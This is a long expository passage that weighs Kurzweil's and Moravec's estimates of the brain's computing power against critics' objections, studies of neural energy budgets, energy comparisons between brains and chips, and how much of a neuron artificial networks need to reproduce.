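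Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to do so in the 2020s. The V100 chip reached 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2017, although one of its operations is not quite the same as an instruction on a 1998 processor.

### Kurzweil on the neuron's life support

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on speech recognition for decades, adopted Moravec's estimate and added a reason for ignoring most of the neuron's complexity. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* says that "most of the complexity of a human neuron" serves to keep the cell alive, not to process information. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeats the sentence almost word for word.

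Kurzweil was writing about complexity, meaning how much machinery the cell contains, not about how much of its energy a neuron spends on staying alive. A cell might use thousands of kinds of protein for upkeep and still burn most of its fuel in one kind of pump, so measurements of where the brain's energy goes cannot settle whether Kurzweil was right. He did not count genes, proteins or chemical reactions to support his claim.

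In the same book, Kurzweil held up the brain as a model for energy use. The power a processor needs rises with the square of its voltage, and a slower processor can run at a lower voltage. Many slow processors can therefore do the same work as a single fast one with less heat. Kurzweil pointed out that the brain already works this way, with about 100 trillion slow connections that run cool, and he expected chip designers to take the same approach.

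His claim about complexity is plausible. A liver cell also has to copy its genes, build proteins and repair its membrane, and it does little that anyone would call computing. But the same machinery can serve both upkeep and computing. The neuroscientist Eric Kandel found that sea slugs form memories through chemical and genetic processes inside their neurons, so some of the machinery that keeps the cell alive also helps it store what the animal has learned. An engineer who knows that most of the machinery is for upkeep still doesn't know which parts to leave out. To find out, someone has to change or remove a part and check whether the cell's signals stay the same.

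In *Another Formula for Intelligence*, a magazine column, Kurzweil described the neuron's chemistry as complex but its basic calculation as simple, in effect a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with adjustable weights. Researchers have since paid more attention to calculations that a neuron may do in its branches before its inputs reach the cell body, as Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes.

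Kurzweil supported the simpler picture with two comparisons. One was an artificial pancreas, an implant that measures a patient's blood glucose and releases insulin to control it. The implant does this without simulating pancreatic cells, and he saw no reason why it should. The comparison works because doctors know which function they want to replace and can leave out others, such as making digestive enzymes and other hormones. But nobody has a comparable list of the brain's functions.

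Kurzweil also compared brain regions to a circuit that multiplies two numbers. Describing the physics of one transistor takes complicated equations, but a few formulas describe a multiplier made from hundreds of transistors. He expected brain regions to be simpler to describe than their neurons in the same way. A multiplier is simple, however, because its designers made each stage restore signals to a clean 0 or 1, which keeps the quirks of individual transistors from reaching the output. Neurons evolved without such a rule, so a quirk of the cell could have become part of the calculation. Mead's circuits show that a device's quirks can be used this way, since they calculate with the transistor physics that digital designers suppress.

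Kurzweil still wanted researchers to scan the brain, extract the methods of each region and run them on faster hardware. He noted that aircraft do not reproduce the anatomy of birds, but he expected technology to move closer to nature as scientists learned more about how nature works. He also praised Mead's analogue circuits as potentially thousands of times more efficient than digital ones, though he thought most researchers would choose software because analogue chips take so long to design.

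### How much computing Kurzweil allowed

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil collected other estimates made with Moravec's method. Lloyd Watts, who modelled the human hearing system, estimated that locating a sound as well as a person does, by comparing when it reaches each ear, takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. A group at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, with 10⁸ calculations a second. Kurzweil scaled both figures up to the whole brain.

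| What the machine reproduces | Calculations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Edge and movement detection, scaled up by weight | 10¹⁴ |
| Locating sounds, scaled up by share of neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| A patch of cerebellum, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil's working figure, chosen to be cautious | 10¹⁶ |
| Every neuron, including effects within its branches | 10¹⁹ |

Kurzweil calculated the last row differently. He assumed that 10¹¹ neurons have 1,000 connections each and that each connection acts once every 5 milliseconds, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ events a second in total. Detailed models of neurons suggested that each event needs about 1,000 calculations. He thought this much detail was necessary only to copy a particular person's mind, including all its memories.

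He took the rough agreement among the first three rows as a sign that the method was sound. But all three come from regions that handle the senses or movement, where engineers already had working programs. They offer little evidence about the parts of the cortex that people use to reason, which matter most to the argument.

### Critics who thought the chemistry computes

Neuroscientists objected that nobody knew what a machine had to reproduce. The journalist John Horgan collected their views in *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, published in Scientific American. When he asked how brains make minds, Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion".

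Much of the uncertainty concerns how spikes carry information. Horgan gives the example of two neurons whose activity over six moments is 010101 and 100011, where 1 stands for a spike. If only the firing rate matters, the two messages are the same, because each contains three spikes, and a machine that keeps only firing rates would be adequate. If timing also matters, the messages can mean different things, and such a machine would lose information. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubted that one code would explain everything, since hearing depends on changes within a tiny fraction of a second, while smells come and go slowly. An engineer might then have to decide separately for each brain region and each sense what to leave out.

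The British neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also processes information through genetic, hormonal and other mechanisms, both inside neurons and across large areas of tissue. If he was right, estimates like Kurzweil's, which start by counting events at synapses, would miss part of the brain's work. Horgan suggested that they might be too low by many orders of magnitude, though Rose gave no figure. But switching on a gene or spreading a hormone takes far longer than a spike, so a machine might be able to track such processes with relatively few calculations, unless it had to follow individual molecules.

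Rose also imagined a "cerebroscope", a device that records everything happening in a brain. He argued that it still could not reveal what he felt on seeing a red bus, because his response would depend on his whole history, including nearly being run over by a bus as a child. This is an objection to copying a particular person, but a machine can recognise buses without having that person's history.

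David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that nobody could dismiss the role of the brain's chemical makeup in advance. The debate was published as *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). He compared the problem with the search for a cheaper source of ultramarine, a blue pigment that painters once got only from the stone lapis lazuli. Chemists eventually made it artificially, but until they succeeded, nobody was entitled to assume that they could. The example fits a stricter kind of copying than Kurzweil had in mind, since artificial ultramarine is essentially the same compound as the natural one.

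Gelernter's objection was about consciousness, the private experience of having thoughts and feelings. He accepted that software might one day produce "powerful unconscious intelligence" and that it could be useful, so his objection leaves open whether a machine without the brain's chemistry could do the brain's work.

Kurzweil gave two different replies. The first was that a machine can skip the chemistry, as the artificial pancreas does, and reproduce what a brain region achieves, which requires someone to know what that is. The second, made in the debate with Gelernter, was that a digital computer can simulate any chemical process at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. That answers Rose in principle, but more detail takes more computing. By Kurzweil's own figures, simulating individual neurons takes a thousand times as much computing as reproducing the functions of brain regions,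 and Sandberg and Bostrom very roughly estimated that simulating a brain at the level of single molecules would take 10⁴³ operations a second.

Kurzweil thought such errors would matter little because computers were improving so quickly. He calculated that if his estimate were a thousand times too low, the machines he predicted would arrive only about eight years later, and if it were a million times too low, about fifteen years later. This reasoning supports his forecast but not the claim about speed, because a simulation that needs a thousand times as many calculations runs a thousand times more slowly on the same computer.

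Some experiments supported replacing neurons. Researchers at the Institute for Nonlinear Science in San Diego connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of pattern as a wholly biological one. At a conference reported in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil called the experiments "not definitive" but thought they showed that the electronic models were close. The experiments tested whether an electronic part can stand in for a cell among its neighbours, but they could not test whether electronics is faster, because the electronic neurons had to keep time with the lobster's.

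### Kurzweil's and Bostrom's speed ratios

Kurzweil gave several figures for how much faster electronic circuits are than neurons. In his 2001 essay he wrote "more than ten million times", based on 200 calculations a second at each of the brain's connections. A ratio of ten million requires a circuit that performs 2 billion steps a second, about the clock rate of a fast processor at the time. In 2005 he wrote "more than one million times" in one chapter and "several million times" in another.

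The figures differ because he compared different things, not because chips had become slower. In one passage of the 2005 book, he compared the billionths of a second a computer takes for a calculation with the thousandths of a second a signal takes to pass between neurons, which gives a ratio of one million. Elsewhere he allowed a synapse 5 milliseconds to reset, and using that figure instead gives a ratio of five million.

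The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison again in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might surpass people. He put the top firing rate of neurons at about 200 spikes a second and the clock rate of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times higher. He also compared signal speeds. Signals travel along an axon at 120 metres a second at most, while light, which could carry messages between processors, travels at 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times faster.

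Both ratios depend on which figures are used. The firing rates that Wang and colleagues measured lower Bostrom's first ratio to between 4 and 6 million. His second ratio uses the speed of light, which is the right comparison for optical links between chips, but signals in the wires inside a chip travel only about 80,000 times as fast as a spike in his fastest axons.

Bostrom also drew a conclusion about size. If any two parts of a thinking system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. At 120 metres a second it covers 60 centimetres in that time, so a brain could not be much wider than that. At the speed of light it covers 1,500 kilometres. This use of the ratio between the two speeds is sound, because it concerns only how far a signal travels in a given time.

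### From fast circuits to fast thinking

Kurzweil sometimes went straight from the speed of the parts to the speed of thought. Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that "our thinking is extremely slow" and gave the slowness of neural signals as the reason. Later in the book he allowed for the brain's parallel design, and in *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he described a hundred trillion connections working at once as making up for their slowness. By that account, slow signals alone do not make thought slow. Whether faster circuits mean faster thought became a dispute of its own in the 2020s.

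He expected IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, then under construction, to perform 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing his estimates for the brain by this number gives the time the computer would need to reproduce one second of brain activity, supposing that somebody had written the program and that it used the machine perfectly:

| Calculations per second to match a brain | Time Blue Gene/L needs for one second of brain activity |
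|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (functions, lowest estimate) | 0.3 seconds |
| 10¹⁶ (functions, Kurzweil's working figure) | 28 seconds |
| 10¹⁹ (every neuron in detail) | almost 8 hours |

The circuits are the same in every row, and Kurzweil estimated that they are at least a million times faster than neurons. Depending on how much of the brain's detail the program had to include, the machine could think about three times faster than a person or tens of thousands of times slower. Kurzweil estimated that a personal computer in 2005 could do about 10⁹ calculations a second. At his working figure for the brain's computation, it would need nearly four months to simulate one second of brain activity.

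Moravec had noticed a related pattern in the history of computers. Dividing a machine's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it takes to run once through everything it stores. This was about a second for the first electronic computers, which had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. It was still about a second for the largest supercomputers of 1998, which had a trillion bytes and did a trillion calculations a second. Calculation had become hundreds of millions of times faster, and people had used the gain to run bigger programs. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁴ bytes, one each, so a computer with that much memory and his 10¹⁴ instructions a second would also take about a second.

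To think ten million times faster than a person, a machine would have to do the brain's calculations ten million times faster. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so the machine would have to do 2 × 10²³ a second. That would take 2 billion V100 chips drawing about 600 gigawatts, more than the United States' average electricity use. On Moravec's estimate, 10 million chips and 3 gigawatts would be enough.

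Distance also limits speed. At ten million times the brain's speed, a step that takes a neuron 5 milliseconds has to finish in half a nanosecond. Light travels 15 centimetres in that time, so even on Moravec's estimate, a signal could not cross a machine of 10 million chips within one step.

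## 2001 to 2025: measurements of where the brain's energy goes

The brain's energy use is easier to measure than the complexity Kurzweil wrote about. From 2001 onwards, neuroscientists estimated how much of that energy each process uses. Their estimates can be used to test the premise that a neuron uses most of its resources to stay alive.

### How to build an energy budget

Cells carry energy in a small molecule called ATP and release it by splitting the molecule. One ATP gives roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and a cell makes about 30 of them from each molecule of glucose. When a neuron signals, most of the ATP goes to the pumps in its membrane, which push out the sodium that came in. Each pump cycle uses one ATP and removes three sodium ions, so dividing the number of sodium ions a process lets in by three gives the ATP needed to remove them.

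Researchers estimate how many ions enter during one event, such as a spike, divide by three to get ATP, and multiply by the number of events per second. They do the same for synapses and for the slow leak of sodium into a resting cell, and add up the results. Then they compare the total with the fuel the tissue burns, which Louis Sokoloff and colleagues measured in rats in 1977. Their results equal 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute, depending on the region (a micromole is 6 × 10¹⁷ molecules). BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage*, an entry in a Harvard database, gives 21 for the whole brain, so the cortex burns fuel faster than average.

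*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) gives figures for the energy that spikes use in rat cortex, and *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives them per neuron.

1. A spike raises the membrane voltage by about 0.1 volts. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and the published result implies about 460 picofarads for a whole neuron with its branches. Charging it takes 460 × 10⁻¹² × 0.1 = 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs.
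2. One sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so at least 290 million ions must enter.
3. Some potassium leaves while sodium is still entering, which cancels part of the effect. The neuron therefore lets in 1.24 times the minimum, about 360 million ions.
4. At three ions per ATP, one spike costs 119 million ATP.
5. At the assumed average of 4 spikes a second, spikes cost about 475 million ATP per second.

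All signalling in such a neuron, including its synapses and resting voltage, uses about 2.2 billion ATP molecules per second, so spikes account for 21 per cent. A gram of rat cortex contains about 92 million neurons, so signalling uses a total of 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

### Cheaper spikes

Howarth and colleagues revised a budget for rodent cortex that Attwell and Laughlin had published a decade earlier as *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). The amounts in the table, in micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, are each share multiplied by the total.

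| What the ATP pays for | Share, 2001 | Amount, 2001 | Share, 2012 | Amount, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 14.1 | 21% | 4.3 |
| Currents through receptors in the receiving cell | 34% | 10.2 | 50% | 10.2 |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 3.9 | 20% | 4.1 |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 1.8 | 9% | 1.8 |
| All signalling | 100% | 30 | 100% | 20.4 |

Only the energy estimate for spikes changed much. In step 3, Attwell and Laughlin had used a factor of 4 instead of 1.24, because nobody had a good figure for mammals and the physiologist Alan Hodgkin had estimated 4 for the squid giant axon. Recordings published in 2009 showed that sodium and potassium currents overlap much less in mammalian neurons, so a spike wastes little sodium. The energy estimate for synapses stayed the same, so they make up a larger share of a smaller total.

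Because the 2012 budget assigned less energy to each spike, it left more of the measured consumption unexplained. Of the 33 to 50 micromoles measured, it leaves 38 to 59 per cent for housekeeping, compared with 9 to 40 per cent in the 2001 budget. Howarth and colleagues thought uncertainty about housekeeping was the most likely reason for the gap. Earlier studies had put housekeeping at anywhere from 25 per cent of total energy use in rodent grey matter to 50 per cent in the whole brain.

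However, the gap is a poor measure of housekeeping because it also includes any error in the signalling estimate. By the 2012 figures, each additional spike per second adds about 4 micromoles to signalling use. If rat neurons averaged 7 spikes a second instead of 4, signalling would use about 33 micromoles and leave nothing for housekeeping in the least active regions. The energy estimate for synapses may also be too low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, cites experiments in which blocking ATP production quickly stopped nerve endings from taking back the small packets that hold transmitter, which suggests that recycling them uses more energy than the budgets include.

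The shares also vary between types of neuron. In the cerebellum, granule cells are tiny and receive about four inputs each, but their axons are about 4.5 millimetres long. Howarth and colleagues calculated that granule cells use 71 per cent of their signalling energy to maintain their resting voltage, while the much larger Purkinje cells, with about 26,000 active inputs, use 9 per cent. Because there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, the resting voltage takes 54 per cent of the signalling energy in the cerebellum, compared with 20 per cent in the cortex.

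### How often a human neuron can afford to fire

Human neurons are larger than a rat's and make more synapses, so Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled up the 2001 energy budget. He assumed that the average human cortical neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and 17,500 synapses, and that half the synapses fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. By his estimate, one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of this energy goes to the currents that the spike sets off in other cells.

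Lennie then started from the cortex's total energy supply and calculated how much was left for spikes. Brain scans show that human cortex turns its glucose into about 12 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, roughly a third of the rat's rate. Drugs that stop the sodium pumps cut energy use by about half, so he allotted half the total to the pumps. Most of that maintains resting voltages, which take 28 per cent of the total in neurons and 10 per cent in glia, the cells that surround and support neurons. Only about 13 per cent remains for spikes and their effects. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is enough for each to fire an average of 0.16 spikes a second, or one every six seconds.

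A neuron that is signalling strongly might fire 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, and the energy supply would allow only 1 neuron in 312 to do this at once, even if all the others stayed silent. Lennie concluded that the brain has to represent things with few active neurons and move its energy supply between regions as tasks change. Glucose use in visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to flickering patterns, and he estimated that between 1 neuron in 63 and 1 in 25 might be active there. If every neuron averaged 100 spikes a second, the cortex would use 79 times its normal energy. Only a few cells at a time can therefore fire at the rates of several hundred spikes a second that Wang and colleagues recorded, and usually only in short bursts.

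Lennie used the squid factor for spikes. Replacing it with 1.24 lowers the energy per spike by about a quarter and raises the average firing rate that the energy supply can support to about 0.22 spikes a second. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to make the energy per spike as low as he thought possible, the average rose to 0.94. Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 covers all these values.

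The remaining energy, close to half the total, went to processes that Lennie considered unrelated to signalling, such as moving material along axons and dendrites. He calculated this share by subtraction and included in it the energy used for chemical signalling inside cells. If Rose was right that some of this chemical signalling processes information, not all of the remaining energy is upkeep.

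### What housekeeping consists of

Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, tried to directly measure the energy that brain cells use for housekeeping. They kept slices of brain from young rats alive, blocked one process at a time, and tracked the oxygen level in the tissue with a fine electrode. Oxygen diffuses into a slice while the cells use it, so the researchers could calculate the rate of use from the oxygen level with a diffusion equation.

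Among the housekeeping processes, maintaining the cell's internal skeleton used the most energy. Neurons continually take apart and rebuild filaments of the protein actin, which accounted for 25 per cent of the oxygen used, and larger tubes called microtubules, which accounted for 22 per cent. Making fats took another 18 per cent, and making proteins took little. These figures come from brain slices from young rats. A slice has lost most of the input that keeps neurons busy in a living animal, and young rats are still growing, so the percentages show which housekeeping processes use the most energy but not their share of an adult brain's energy use. Even so, Engl and colleagues accepted that only about half the brain's energy consumption is directly related to information processing.

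A more recent computer model, described in *How energy determines spatial localisation and copy number of molecules in neurons*, gives a different result for proteins. It puts the energy needed to maintain a neuron's proteins at about 650 million ATP per second, even without the 5 per cent of protein types that need the most. That is more than the 475 million that a rat neuron uses for spikes. In the model, a few very abundant proteins also need about a billion ATP per second each. Three of these would use as much as an entire rat cortical neuron, which uses about 3 billion if housekeeping takes a quarter. The model's highest figures are therefore hard to reconcile with measured fuel use, at least for neurons of that size.

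Other estimates of the non-signalling share are lower. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a 2014 review, reports that signalling uses about four times as much energy as non-signalling processes, which puts the non-signalling share at about 20 per cent. Laughlin put the share at about a quarter for mouse cortex in an interview with Richardson (2019) in *Ask an Expert*.

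Some of what these studies call housekeeping may serve learning. Synapses on many neurons sit on small bumps called spines, which get their shape from the protein actin. When a synapse strengthens, its spine usually grows, which takes actin and new membrane. At least part of this energy therefore goes to a job that a learning machine must also do.

### Computation and communication

William Levy and Victoria Calvert of the University of Virginia divided the energy differently, into what neurons use to compute and what they use to send the results. They defined a neuron's computation as adding up its inputs, and the energy for this as the ATP needed to pump out the ions that enter during excitatory currents. Communication includes firing spikes, maintaining the axon's resting voltage, and recycling transmitter packets.

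Levy and Calvert's 2020 preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts and communication more than 20 times as much. The published version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), raised the ratio to 35. Lennie's older figures give a similar result for computation. He estimated that spikes use about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per minute across the human cortex. A little over half of that energy, about 0.3 watts, restores ions after synaptic currents.

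Although the figure for computation is small, Levy and Calvert also noted that a neuron adding up its inputs uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as Landauer's limit, the minimum that physics allows. They argued that the extra energy is worthwhile given how much communication uses.

Their definition counts the energy used by spikes as communication, although a neuron would have no inputs to add without them. Their estimate also differs sharply from the rat budget, in which currents in receiving cells use half of all signalling energy. Much of the difference comes from firing rates. Synaptic currents use energy only when spikes arrive, while maintaining the resting voltage takes the same energy whether or not a neuron fires. Lennie's estimated firing rate for human neurons is 25 times lower than the 4 spikes a second that Howarth and colleagues assumed for rats.

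The energy neurons spend on adding up inputs makes their output more precise. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* describes recordings from awake mice, some on a restricted diet, as they watched a film of natural scenes. Excitatory currents in the visual cortex of the food-restricted mice were 29 per cent smaller, which cut the ATP needed to reverse them by the same proportion. Their neurons fired as many spikes as before, but the spikes carried less precise information about what the mice saw.

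### The cost of hard thinking

Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain would be highly invasive, so researchers infer energy use from scans. Positron-emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive substance that resembles glucose. Cells take it up and begin to break it down but cannot finish, so it collects where they use the most glucose. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) notes that glucose supplies the vast majority of the brain's ATP, though the brain can also use some amino acids.

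Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that a demanding task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than rest. They put the brain's power at about 17 watts, so hard thinking adds less than 1 watt, or about 3 kilojoules an hour, which is less than one food calorie. Individual regions can change much more, as visual cortex does when the eyes open. But while the regions that do the task burn more glucose, others that are active at rest burn less.

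A resting brain is still signalling, so the other 95 per cent of its energy does not go only to keeping cells alive. *The restless brain*, a 2015 review, estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of the brain's energy supports the release and recycling of glutamate, its main excitatory transmitter, in response to spikes, but advises caution about that estimate. According to Jamadar and colleagues, the resting brain also does work unrelated to any immediate task, such as consolidating memories. They describe theoretical work suggesting that constant background activity lets neurons respond quickly, and that a much quieter brain would be slow to start a task.

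The 5 per cent figure therefore shows how little the brain's power use varies with what a person is doing. Finding how much of that power goes to upkeep requires the energy budgets.

### Three readings of the life-support claim

"Life support" could mean housekeeping alone. It could also include maintaining the resting voltage, which Howarth and colleagues count as signalling but Jamadar and colleagues count as non-signalling. The broadest meaning could cover everything except adding up inputs. The table gives the share of total energy that each meaning covers in several budgets. Shares that a budget does not state are sums or differences of its published figures. The Howarth budget appears twice because housekeeping might take either a quarter or half of the total.

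| Budget | Housekeeping only | Housekeeping and resting voltage | Everything except adding up inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex, Howarth and colleagues, low housekeeping | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| Rat cortex, Howarth and colleagues, high housekeeping | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Rat cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues | 38% | 72% | 86% |
| Human cortex, Lennie | about 48% | about 86% | about 93% |
| Grey matter, Jamadar and colleagues | 11% | 31% | 51% |
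| White matter, Jamadar and colleagues | 24% | 82% | at least 82% |

Estimates for housekeeping alone range from about a tenth to half of the energy, so it isn't a majority in any row. It could exceed half in the most active regions of rat cortex, but only if it accounts for all the fuel that the 2012 signalling budget leaves unexplained. If "staying alive" means housekeeping alone, which is closest to its ordinary meaning, the claim is probably false.

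The share of energy that goes to upkeep and the resting voltage depends on the tissue. It is clearly more than half in the cerebellum and in white matter, which consists mainly of long insulated axons with few synapses. It is also more than half in human cortex on Lennie's figures, but not in the budget for grey matter that Jamadar and colleagues use. By their figures, upkeep and the resting voltage would make up most of the whole brain's consumption only if white matter used more than 37 per cent of the brain's energy. White matter probably uses less, since grey matter uses energy faster than the brain's average.

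There is also good reason not to count the energy spent on the resting voltage as life support. Many cells that never signal also pump sodium, but neurons hold their voltage across a very large area of membrane so they are ready to fire. If its voltage ran down, a neuron would stop signalling within minutes, long before a shortage of new proteins or fats harmed it.

The widest reading is true in every row, though only just for grey matter in Jamadar and colleagues' budget. It is true because it counts spikes and transmitter release as life support, although neurons use them to pass on their results. A machine that does the same work also has to move signals between its parts. The widest reading therefore supports a different claim, that brains use far more energy to move information than to combine it, as do chips.

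### Whether to subtract the upkeep

An engineer working out what a replacement for the brain must do can leave out most housekeeping, since silicon doesn't need fresh membrane. But housekeeping belongs in a comparison of how much energy a brain and a chip use, because a brain cannot work without it. Jamadar and colleagues note that even a brief interruption in the brain's glucose can cause seizures or loss of consciousness. Subtracting housekeeping from the brain's total would also be unfair unless the chip's overheads were subtracted too.

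*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper, cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.02 picojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1,300 picojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Chips keep numbers nearby and reuse them so that they don't have to fetch from memory for every operation, but the V100 chip's total power use still comes to about 3 picojoules per operation.

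Lennie's figures give a similar split for the human cortex. The currents that one spike sets off use 1.2 billion ATP molecules, or about 0.006 picojoules for each of 17,500 synapses. The cortex as a whole burns glucose at about 9 watts and performs roughly 5 × 10¹³ synaptic operations a second, so it uses about 0.17 picojoules per operation in total.

| | Arithmetic or adding-up only | All power included |
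|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, per synaptic operation | 0.006 picojoules | 0.17 picojoules |
| Chip, per operation | 0.02 picojoules | 3 picojoules |

Counting only the energy used for addition, a chip uses about 3 times as much as the brain. Counting everything, the V100 uses about 18 times as much as the brain, and newer chips that use under 1 picojoule use less than 6 times as much. Comparing the brain's addition alone with the V100's total makes the brain look 500 times better, while comparing the brain's total with the chip's addition alone makes the chip look 8 times better. These ratios are rough, because a spike arriving at a synapse is not the same as an addition, and a chip also has to multiply. But they show that the choice of what to subtract can change which side appears to use less energy.

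Some of the brain's energy overheads have close counterparts in a computer. Transistors leak current even when not switching, and ordinary memory chips have to rewrite every bit many times a second to retain it, much as a neuron has to keep pumping ions to hold its voltage. A brain loses roughly half the energy in glucose when it makes ATP, and a computer loses some of its electricity in power supplies. Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain's 17 watts with a computing cluster that draws about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. The 17 watts includes all of the brain's overheads, but comparing efficiency also requires a measure of how much work each system does. For language models, researchers can measure the joules used per word of output.

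Hard thinking raises the brain's power use by about a watt over rest. In a comparison of the energy used for a single task, the matching figure for a chip is its power when running a program minus its idle power, not its full rating.

A running chip has no good counterpart to the brain's housekeeping, because it does not rebuild its parts. A factory uses energy to make the chip once, and the chip's owner replaces it after some years. The brain's 17 to 20 watts cover both running the brain and renewing much of its material, while a chip's power rating covers only running it. A comparison that counts the brain's housekeeping energy should therefore also count a share of the energy used to manufacture the chip.

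## 2012 to 2026: how much of a neuron a machine has to reproduce

Energy budgets show how a neuron uses energy, but not which parts of the cell a machine has to reproduce. Since 2012, evidence on that question has come from engineers, who have built networks of very simple units and found out which tasks they can do, and from neuroscientists, who have tried to measure how much computing one real neuron does.

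### What the standard unit keeps and drops

Most AI of this period comes from deep learning, which trains networks of many layers by adjusting their weights, the strengths of the connections. In symbols, each unit's weighted sum, bent by a simple function f, is:

y = f(w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the outputs of other units, b is a constant that shifts the threshold, and f is often max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With inputs of 3 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −1, and b = 1, the sum and the output are both 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −1.5 and the output is 0. Without f, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

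The output varies continuously, so it can stand for a firing rate, which the on-off neuron of McCulloch and Pitts could not. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. A single number can carry that message. The unit leaves out most of the rest:

| In a neuron | In the standard unit |
|---|---|
| Spikes | One number per calculation |
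| Timing of inputs | None, since all inputs count as simultaneous |
| Branches (dendrites) that receive inputs separately | One sum over all inputs |
| Chemicals that change how cells respond | Usually nothing comparable |
| Many cell types, most of which either excite or inhibit | Nearly identical units, each able to do both |

The chemicals in the fourth row are neuromodulators, which spread across brain regions and act over seconds to minutes. Molecules released from different branches of the same neuron can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine that nobody would know where to put that in an artificial network. Ramaswamy wants networks to include more biology, and thinks engineers can add it without any chemistry by writing equations that have the same effect on a circuit. In preliminary work, his team found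 that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates.

### What the success of simple units proves

In 2012 a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto won the ImageNet photo-labeling contest by a wide margin. By 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, artificial neural networks had beaten world champions at chess and Go. They could also predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy and write a short story about McDonald's in the style of Jane Austen.

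Each such result proves only that the task in question does not require spikes, dendrites or neuromodulators. Tasks that the networks still do badly may require them, and a more neuron-like unit might have needed less data or power. Engineers left out the details of the brain's cells but borrowed some of its wiring plan. Image networks detect edges first and then larger shapes, an arrangement that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. The idea of learning by changing connections also came from neuroscience, although backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much to change each weight, did not come directly from it.

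Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, make a similar case about models of the brain itself. They constrain artificial networks with a few simple facts about the brain, such as that firing rates cannot be negative and that energy and space are limited. When trained on a task, these networks can predict brain responses, including what single neurons respond to. Whittington and Dorrell think it matters a lot that the brain is a biological system, but that few of its biological details matter.

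Artificial networks typically need an immense amount of training data, while animals learn from much less and keep learning all their lives. *Cracking the Brain's Code* (Tang, 2026), a press release from the University of Southern California, calls the most powerful AI systems far less capable than a fruit fly's brain. That is hard to defend as a general claim, since flies can't play chess or write essays, but it is fair about adapting to new surroundings on very little energy. Ramaswamy's team has proposed that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help networks learn continuously. Nobody has shown that the difference in learning comes from the properties of the cell rather than from the training method.

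### Branches that compute

The strongest evidence that neurons do more than the standard unit comes from their dendrites. A 2025 review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describes human cells in which the upper dendrite produces an electrical pulse of its own when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) operation.

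One standard unit cannot compute XOR. Suppose it switches on when its sum reaches a threshold θ, which must be above zero because the unit should stay off when neither input is active. Each input alone has to switch it on, so w₁ and w₂ must both be at least θ. With both inputs active the sum is then at least 2θ, and the unit switches on when it should be off. But two units and a final sum are enough:

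max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

XOR gives 0 when neither input is active, 1 when only one is, and 0 when both are. A dendrite that computes XOR does the work of a few standard units, so a machine can match it by using more units instead of copying the dendrite.

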